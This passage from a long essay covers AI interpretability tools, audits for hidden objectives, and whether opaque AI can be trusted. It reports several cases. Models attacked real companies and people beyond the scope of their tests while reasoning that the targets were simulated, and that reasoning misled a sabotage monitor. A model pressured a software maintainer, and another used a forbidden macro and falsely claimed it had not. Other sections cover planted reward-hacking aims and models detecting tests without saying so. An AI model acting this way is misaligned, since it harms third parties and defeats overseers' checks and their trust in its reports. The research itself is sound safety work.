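| Research model | None | 94.5% |
| Research model | Fictitious company name in place of the real one | 100% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 0% |

The results for Mythos 5 weaken the July explanation the most. Adding signs that the system was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11% to 88%, but had no clear effect on the model's actions. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either a real system or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real kept it from publishing the package as planned, and it still looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of those reruns.

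Opus 4.7 never claimed to be in a simulation. When the researchers asked, it usually answered that the company was real and that it had permission to attack. When they asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that it had none. It responded strongly to signs that access was forbidden, but it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. It was mistaken about what it was allowed to do, and it was reckless because it rarely checked.

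The research model's decision to stop had encouraged Anthropic in July, but it turned out to be partly luck. The model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, though it might have stopped later in others. Of the three models, this one still fits the July explanation best. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and it always stopped in reruns where its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real. When the researchers added an approved way to abandon an impossible task, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. The design of the test therefore contributed to what happened, as Anthropic had argued from the start.

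### Which evidence was diagnostic

A model would write that it was in a simulation if it had honestly misjudged its surroundings, but also if its reasoning leaned towards whatever allowed it to continue. The written reasoning that Anthropic relied on in July was about as likely in either case, so it could not show which explanation was true.

One of Anthropic's own monitoring systems, a language model that looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, had the same weakness. When the researchers gave it the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when they removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

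The September evidence is more diagnostic. An honestly mistaken model should have become more doubtful as the signs accumulated and more cautious when the researchers made them stronger, but Mythos 5 did neither. Some of the other new evidence is weaker. When the researchers asked the research model whether its reasoning had been biased, it at least partly agreed every time. But the question described the bias, and a model inclined to agree with its questioner might have agreed even if its reasoning had not been biased.

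Besides biased reasoning and honest error, a third possible explanation is that a long record of attacking a target may simply make another attack the most likely next step. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder that the model must leave alone any system not named in its task. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity came in between. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that this "momentum effect" contributed to the biased reasoning. But the bias could instead have kept the attack going, and it is hard to tell from the reruns because they all start from a record that already contains the model's earlier steps.

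Momentum is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The researchers gave eight other models the same record, up to the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. Mythos 5 was the least likely of the nine to hold back, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 held back every time. The text alone did not determine the next step, although a model may be more likely to drop a plan that another model wrote.

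### Whether the models believed anything

Both explanations attribute beliefs to Claude, and it isn't obvious that a language model has any. Anthropic asks what it means for a model to hold a belief, and reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about this. The question is hardest for a model that talks itself into a conclusion. Such a model may help create the belief it appears to be reporting when it writes that it is in a simulation.

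We usually infer what people believe from what they volunteer, what they answer and what they do. These mostly agree in people, but they did not in Mythos 5, which could write that a system might be real, deny that its actions would affect anyone, and act the same way regardless. Its answers also changed when the software replaced a record that had grown too long with a summary. After the second replacement, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact rose from near zero to about 40%, although the model's parameters had not changed. If the model had a belief, it seems to have depended heavily on the text the model was reading.

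This objection counts equally against the claim that Claude "believed" in the simulation and the claim that Claude secretly knew better. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest. The practical part of the dispute doesn't depend on the word "believed". The July explanation implied that the models would have held back if they had seen better evidence of where they were. The reruns tested this directly, and Mythos 5 held back only when the evidence was unmistakable.

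### Later findings and the METR investigation

A separate incident supports the September assessment. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, as AISI (2026) describes it, the model tried to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting harmful code. AISI had enabled the internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration that left the environment open cannot explain these actions.

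AISI ran its own experiments in simulated versions of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This evidence is valuable because it comes from outside Anthropic, though it concerns a different incident.

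The two investigations may have reached different conclusions about how much a warning helps. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that when AISI edited the summary of the model's progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic found that a warning about harm to real people made the model much less likely to start the attack, but that the model rarely stopped once the attack was under way. The wording and timing of the warnings may explain the difference.

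Simulations can't easily settle such questions, because a model that is justified in concluding that its surroundings are fake looks the same in them as one that is biased towards that conclusion. In its simulated version of the July tests, Anthropic recorded severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with the newer Mythos 5.1. In every one of those runs, the model had written, this time correctly, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence against a model even when its reasoning mentions a simulation.

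Anthropic's assessment of the July incidents still needs an independent check. The company investigated its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify their reasoning and answers, and it could not check every classification by hand. It has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can examine that case. It has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR has access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains that METR's November report on Anthropic was about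 AI research at the company and separate from the investigation.

METR may find it hardest to determine whether Mythos 5 ever internally represented a system as real while writing that it was simulated. Anthropic looked for signs of this with a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the translation indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can confabulate too.

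## When explanations read from inside a model can be believed

According to premise 6, only evidence about a model's mechanism can make up for what tests miss. That evidence would then have to be more reliable than the model's own account, and some of it is. But researchers increasingly study a model's internals with tools that describe activations in paragraphs of English, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 records. Like any other text, these descriptions can be fluent but false.

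Some internal explanations pass a strict test, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses one of these explanations as its benchmark. Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is diagnostic because the replacement should have made no difference if the Texas feature had played no part in the answer. However, producing the explanation took a great deal of work for one prompt. The features also belonged to a second network trained to imitate Claude, so the explanation's reliability depends partly on how well that network imitated it.

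### Features and their labels

Researchers often get such features from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding the activations accurately from few features, whether or not the features mean anything to people, so someone has to name them afterwards. A typical autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *DECODE*), so researchers usually leave the naming to a language model. It reads snippets of text that activate a feature and writes a label, and a language model also grades the label. If a feature responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label will probably be "mathematics".

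A label can fit a feature's strongest examples and fail elsewhere. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that when researchers looked more closely at features that had seemed clear, a feature they took to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Kim and colleagues describe the opposite fault, in which a feature seems to track a concept but stays inactive in arbitrary cases that another feature detects. If a company monitored its model with a feature labelled "deception", the first fault would cause false alarms and the second would let some deception go undetected. Neither fault would be obvious to someone who had read only the feature's strongest examples.

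### From activations to text and back

Natural language autoencoders do away with the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study and works like this:

1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer and one position in the text.
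2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. The training program measures the error. It adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller and rewards the verbaliser for paragraphs that led to small errors.

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activations from the paragraphs alone, the paragraphs must contain much of the same information. Nobody needs to know beforehand what the activations mean. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

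variance explained = 1 − (average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance between the original activations and their mean)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of what always producing the mean would give.

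The paragraphs can score well without being readable, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the score rose. To prevent this, Anthropic first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. This first stage alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to the style it had learned. Because its fluency comes from Claude's guesses and the penalty, that fluency is not evidence that it describes activations correctly.

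### Findings that other evidence confirmed

Anthropic used the method while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model had written anything in that language, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The text also suggested that the model took the user for a non-native speaker of English. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one prompt, the model still replied in Russian.

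A clue from the verbaliser's output led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data. These examples, rather than the verbaliser's output, are the evidence for the explanation, because the researchers might well not have found them if they had been wrong.

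The researchers checked another finding by editing the verbaliser's text. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The verbaliser's text for the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, as if Claude had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, "habit" with "house" and carrots with cheese. They had the reconstructor turn both versions of the text into activations, then added the difference to Claude's activations at the end of the line. Claude changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

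Activations made from a text full of mice might make the word "mouse" more likely whether or not Claude had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the text so that even numbers brought a penalty, and added the difference as before, Claude gave odd numbers more often than after random changes to its activations. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur in the public version of the model.

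Šekrst and Geld accept that these activations affect Claude's answers but doubt that the experiment reveals a belief. Adding the difference may work much like adding a sentence about penalties to the prompt. The activations could represent the instructions, or a tendency towards certain answers, instead of a belief, and Claude would respond the same way.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to check if the model doesn't write about it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail the engineer. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test. The verbaliser's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

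To measure such awareness, the researchers sampled 50 positions from Claude's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if the text for any of them referred to a test. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 sets of tests, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports rates including 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations with users. The last figure is the most useful control because it shows that the method doesn't find suspicion everywhere.

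The researchers also tried to change how suspicious the model was. The count rose when they pushed Claude's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. When Claude rewrote the prompts to look more like real requests, the count fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could be due to chance. So something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a model that only detected artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same results.

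For anyone who relies on test results, whether the model behaves differently when it registers these things matters more than whether "belief" is the right word. The counts do not show that it does, and they aren't probabilities. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Claude expressed openly, apparently because the 50 sampled positions often missed the relevant passage. Reading every position is rarely possible because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each one, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a model suspected nothing.

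### Audits of a deliberately misaligned model

The most direct way to test such tools is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether the tools reveal it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a Claude model the hidden aim of exploiting its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These ranged from a harmless liking for recipes with chocolate to a harmful aversion to advising people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

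Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three discovered the aim. They used sparse autoencoders, experiments on the model's behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The game shows that auditors with enough access can find a hidden aim. However, the three successful teams may not have needed to look inside the model, because they also had the training data.

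Later experiments suggest that the human teams' success depended largely on the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues replaced the teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching for those documents, which may not exist in a real case.

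Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text and gave them to agents that had no access to the model's training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the verbaliser's text for that response, and found a reference to known biases of reward models. Anthropic reports that agents uncovered the aim in 12% to 15% of audits with the natural language autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed individual biases, such as the one about chocolate, but not what connected them.

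Two features of this experiment made it easier than a real audit. The researchers read the activations just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. When they instead read activations two thirds of the way through, as they had for the other Claude models, the verbaliser's output still mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The agents also knew that the model was misaligned and had to find out why, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

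The source of the verbaliser's information is also unclear. It began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the fictional paper, and its text may reflect that knowledge as well as the activations. An auditor might not mind, since the copy got that knowledge from the misaligned model. But if the text does reflect it, it would be wrong to treat the text as a record of what was active when the model suggested chocolate.

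#### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones, as Szablewski and colleagues showed with their small quirky models. *Would this change your answer?* tested the same kinds of tool on behaviour that arose by itself. Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). It gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

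Claude Opus 4.8 read many such transcripts and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. In some trials it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of these tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The tools' output nearly always described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the changes that altered the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text identified the cause for only 0.6%. The autoencoder seems better at showing what a model represents than why the model acted.

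Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar when they tested whether the verbaliser's text could reveal that a misleading hint, rather than ordinary confusion, had caused a model's wrong answer. Results improved early in training and then plateaued, whatever changes they made to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If so, better descriptions of the same activations won't help, and researchers will have to change the prompt and observe what the model does.

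### False details

The verbaliser's text often contains obviously false claims. In the rhyme example, it attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation that contained nothing like it. For a passage about Korean history, it named a historical source that the passage never mentioned, though the source was about the right dynasty.

This is typical of the errors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found. They had a language model extract checkable claims from the texts for Opus 4.6 and compare each with what Claude had read. About 64% of claims about general themes were correct, but only 28% of claims about named people, places or works were, and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes and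 give little weight to any single statement.

Versions for other models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. For each version, more than 75% of the claims in its explanations were contradicted or unsupported by the original passage. Even so, the explanations contained enough information for another language model, reading only them, to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

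Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the proportion of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved.

### An autoencoder that started from falsehoods

A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, shows how poorly the score can measure whether explanations are true. The researchers trained one natural language autoencoder in the normal way and another whose first training stage used deliberately false summaries written by Claude. Given an advertisement for a workshop on a Latin American textile craft, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Both autoencoders had the same main training, which rewards only reconstruction.

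| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 61% | 33% |
| Variance explained at the end | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Here, a claim is "plausible" if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the passage the model had read. The autoencoder that started from falsehoods ended with nearly the same score as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training made the normal autoencoder's claims less accurate as well.

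A reconstructor can rebuild activations from false statements partly because a few true details among them can be enough. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the activations at that position depend heavily on that word. Another autoencoder, trained only on the paragraph about the end of the passage, still explained 67% of the variance.

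False claims can also carry information if the errors follow a pattern. If a verbaliser wrote "Portugal" whenever a passage was about Peru, the reconstructor could learn to treat "Portugal" as Peru. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such private codes in all five ordinary training runs on small artificial problems whose true answers were known. A separately trained reconstructor mostly couldn't use the codes, which confirmed that they were private to the original verbaliser and reconstructor.

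Codes of this kind don't seem to explain the errors in the released autoencoders, because the autoencoders still reconstruct well after someone rewords the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues even translated the text into French with little loss in reconstruction.

Training removes material that is useless for reconstruction. When the replication team added "I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's summaries, the verbaliser dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. But training can leave in a false statement if it helps the reconstructor.

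The study covered one small, rather old model and used 20,000 training documents, compared with 100,000 for Anthropic's released autoencoder for the same model. The 99.3% figure comes from an autoencoder built to start badly and doesn't apply to Anthropic's own tools. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims than either of these but explained only 61% of the variance. This supports the main point, since the most truthful of the three explained the least variance.

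### Why the score misses false claims

Šekrst and Geld explain the problem by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing what it does. For example, a description might state that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim identifies the activation, which may be enough for the reconstructor. If the second claim made no difference to the reconstruction, someone could delete it, or replace it with the claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, without changing the score.

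Like the rationale in the scan example, a high reconstruction score is weak evidence for any particular claim in the text, because the score might well have been just as high if the claim were false.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one released autoencoder could tell correct descriptions from false ones. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into activations, and the description whose activations were closest to the originals won. The correct description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", only 60.2% of the time on average over 35 conversations. The standard error was 6.7 points, so that result could still be chance (50%). The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have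 checked them by reading it. The experiment doesn't show how well the method handles claims about the model's own processing.

The score may not depend on most details. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in another released autoencoder's texts, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses information that is there. The score does depend on the general subject, since reconstruction collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words.

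#### The verbaliser's own knowledge

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it has a great deal of knowledge that doesn't come from the activations it is given. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied earlier verbalisation methods that had seemed good at using a model's activations to answer factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. For one Llama model, the better method was right 64% of the time, but the same model also scored 64% when given only the question's text, without any activations. When the researchers set up a test in which the verbaliser had knowledge that the model under study lacked, the verbaliser often answered from its own knowledge. A description can therefore be factually correct but wrong about what information the model under study had.

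Natural language autoencoders can sometimes extract more information from a model than the model can report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read the verbaliser's text for a few of its own activations than when it read the essay. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the period of old books. Claude Opus 4.8 read the documents directly and did much better than Qwen did with either source. Asking a stronger model may therefore be simpler than reading a small model's activations, but this may not be possible when the model under study is the most capable one.

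#### Attempts to make the text more accurate

The obvious remedy is to reward true claims as well as good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing did this briefly at the end of training, with a language model as the judge, and checkable claims became much more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task to reward more kinds of information, which limited the growth of unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

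Both remedies leave a gap, because a judge can check a claim about a Korean king against the original passage but has no such passage for a claim that the model intends to mislead someone. Training that makes the first kind of claim more accurate may or may not improve the second kind.

### Hypotheses and confirmation

The evidence so far supports using natural language autoencoders to suggest hypotheses, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend. Without being prompted, the verbaliser raised the possibility that Claude took an English-speaking user for a Russian, which nobody would have known to ask about. A tool for finding ideas can be wrong quite often and still be useful if its suggestions are easy to check. The verbaliser's text should not count as confirmation of its own claims, however convincing it sounds.

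Šekrst and Geld object that the checks are missing where people need them most. Researchers could look for faulty training data in the Russian case, but they have no comparable way to check for a secret intention. For example, in a training exercise that forbade macros, Claude Mythos Preview used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The verbaliser's text described this line as a trick to mislead a grader. The false line is visible in the program, but the evidence for the motive is much weaker.

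They propose a partial solution based on the rhyme experiment. Researchers would edit the part of the text that describes a motive and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part, and they should mark it as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the edited text predicts. In the macro case, they might replace the grader in the text with an ordinary user and see whether Mythos Preview still adds the false line. This would bring the tool closer to the standard of the Dallas experiment, though it would still test what an activation does and not whether "trick" is the right word for it.

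A text that reveals nothing suspicious is weaker evidence still. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, that an audit finds the aim 15% of the time when there is one, and that it never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden aim is

(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

This is hardly lower than the original 10%. Ten clean audits would bring the probability down to about 2% if each had an independent chance of detecting the aim. But audits of the same model with the same tool are not independent. If the tool reads a layer where the aim doesn't show up, all ten can miss it.

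## Whether an AI system can deserve trust without being interpretable

An audit that finds about one hidden aim in seven is a poor basis for trust. If premise 6 is also right that only evidence about a model's mechanism can make up for what tests miss, then hardly any capable AI system deserves trust today. Many people reject that premise. Doctors and philosophers point out that we already rely on many things whose workings nobody understands. Some AI safety researchers, including the head of a team that studies models' internals, doubt that reading them will ever provide the assurance that tests can't.

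### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known version of the medical argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London argues that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so it is safer to judge a treatment by whether careful trials show that it works. He applies the same standard to diagnostic models. If a hospital chooses a readable model that is two percentage points less accurate than an opaque one, it will misdiagnose 200 more patients in every 10,000. London calls a general preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

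Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque models. But a doctor who prescribes lithium could still prefer a drug that was better understood, and they think doctors can have good reasons to prefer readable models too. A correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it. Suppose that doctors alone diagnose 75% of patients correctly and an opaque model diagnoses 90% correctly. If the doctors follow the model for only half their patients, they will get 82.5% right. If they instead had a readable model that was 87% accurate and followed it for four patients in five, they would get 84.6% right, so the less accurate model would do more good.

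This argument has the awkward consequence of supporting anything that gets doctors to follow a good model, including a fluent explanation with no connection to the model's reasoning. Doctors might also come to accept an opaque model after using it for a while. Shen gives the example of heart patients, who check their pulse by hand when they first get a pacemaker and gradually learn to rely on the device.

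Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object to comparing AI systems with unexplained drugs. Drugs are only one kind of medical tool. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because the operator has to know enough about the machine to control the ways it can fail. They also think doctors' acceptance of unexplained drugs may itself be a problem to fix.

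Trials are also less dependable than the comparison suggests. Cinà and colleagues repeat the familiar complaints that trials often enrol unrepresentative patients, go out of date quickly, cost a great deal and take a long time. These problems don't show that explanations would do better. Cinà and colleagues suggest using explanations to reject implausible models before a trial begins, not to replace trials. For example, doctors could see that the asthma rule was dangerous without sending any patients home. But a tool that speeds up the reconstruction of scans might not need an explanation.

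### Trials that the system may recognise

The drug comparison depends on the thing being tested behaving the same way afterwards. In a good drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, because their expectations could affect the results. The drug itself can't respond to being in a trial, but a capable language model may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.

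Shen's account of AI suggests when a model could behave differently in a test than in use. Shen treats a model as a fixed function, which always gives the same output for the same input, including any random numbers it uses. Its behaviour can therefore change in a test only if something in the input is different. The heart disease model receives the same 11 entries in a trial as on the ward, so nothing in its input distinguishes the two. A hospital can run the model on real patients without acting on its predictions, and compare those predictions with the patients' later diagnoses before deciding whether to use it.

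The comparison with drugs works well for models like this one, though a silent trial would still have missed the asthma problem. Only a trial in which doctors acted on the predictions could have revealed it. Such a trial would expose patients to the same kind of risk as a drug trial. Because of that risk, independent committees monitor drug trials and can stop them early.

The comparison with medicine is much weaker for a model that acts over many steps, such as the ones that attacked real companies in 2026. Its later inputs depend on its own earlier actions, so testers usually have to simulate the world it acts in, and the simulation may contain clues that it is a test. They also can't give it real opportunities to do the most dangerous things. A drug trial gives patients the actual dose, but no responsible company would give a model a real chance to steal a billion dollars just to see what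 it did, so testers have to infer what it would do from milder or artificial cases. This is the best argument for premise 6, and the examples from medicine don't rebut it.

Shen argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust. The claim that it is sufficient is easiest to defend where users can draw plenty of cases from the actual conditions of use and measure how often the model fails. Where they can't, Shen says they must reason from whatever evidence they have about the model's behaviour, and accepts that interpretability can then help. It may require less data, and it can work even when users can't specify exactly what they want from the model, both conditions in which tests leave the largest gap.

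The claim that a model must be run before it can be trusted also applies to readable models. A doctor can read every rule in a small model and still not know how often its predictions are right. But one bad rule can be reason enough to reject a model without running it.

### Belief in a reliable process

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give the medical argument a philosophical basis in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in believing their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Similarly, a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque model's diagnosis if there are good grounds for thinking the model reliable. Such grounds include checks on the software, tests of whether small changes upset its results, its past successes and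 failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a doctor is justified in believing the diagnosis, the choice of treatment still depends on what the patient wants.

Reliabilism faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Every process belongs to many types, and some are more reliable than others. The old pneumonia network was reliable at ranking patients who received the usual care, but it was probably dangerous as a way of deciding whether to send asthmatics home. A hospital that knew only the network's overall reliability had no reason to consider asthmatics separately. Someone who relies on a model's record therefore needs a reason to think that the next case is of the same type as the earlier ones, and knowing the model's mechanism can provide one.

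Reliabilists can point out that interpretability also faces the generality problem. The tools that read a model's internals are themselves processes, and researchers test their reliability on models with planted faults. They then have to ask whether natural faults belong in the same class as planted ones. Interpretability therefore replaces trust in the model's record with trust in the tool's record, which is an improvement only if the tool's record is better or covers different failures.

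### Other means and other minds

Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people want interpretability for other ends, such as preventing discrimination or settling a disagreement between a model and an expert, and can often achieve those ends without it. Some discoveries about AI systems support this. Researchers found that religion affected a model's loan decisions by comparing pairs of applications, and they exposed the shortcut in the pneumonia X-rays by testing at a third hospital system. But somebody had to think of changing the religion or the hospital. In the earlier pneumonia project, a readable model led the researchers to consider asthma. Krishnan's argument therefore works better for faults that people already suspect than for ones they have never thought of.

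Another objection to requiring interpretability is that people aren't held to the same standard. John Zerilli and colleagues observe in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019) that human decision-makers are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Courts ask judges for reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, not brain activity, and Zerilli and colleagues think it unfair to demand a more detailed account from a machine.

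Judges' reasons, however, serve as justifications. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish a justification, which shows why a judgement is a good one, from an explanation, which describes how someone reached it. An appeal court can check whether the law supports a ruling even if the judge's real motive had nothing to do with the law. A model's written reasons can also justify its decision if someone can check them against the case. But they don't show how the model will decide the next case, which is the subject of premise 6.

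We also have evidence about people that we lack about models. A radiologist who can recognise pneumonia in New York can almost certainly recognise it in Indiana, whereas a model may have learned to rely on the metal token in the corner of the X-ray. Radiologists also make different mistakes, while a single model used in a thousand hospitals will make the same mistake in all of them. But a hospital can test a model in an afternoon on a thousand versions of the same case, each with one detail changed, which it can't do with a radiologist. These differences can justify different standards. If a check on a machine is easy to run and informative, it is reasonable to require it even though no one could carry it out on a person.

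### Models built to be read

London assumes that hospitals must sometimes choose between accuracy and understanding. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions...* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes this for many high-stakes decisions. When the data consist of meaningful entries, such as age or number of previous arrests, many models often do about equally well, and some may be simple enough to read.

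Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can take more than a hundred pieces of information, and its formula is secret. A program that searches for short lists of rules found one with similar accuracy. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, or
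- has more than three previous offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. COMPAS is not very accurate, so matching it is a low standard. The rules are also far from fair. They predict an arrest for a 19-year-old man even if he has never committed a crime, but his lawyer can see that and object to it.

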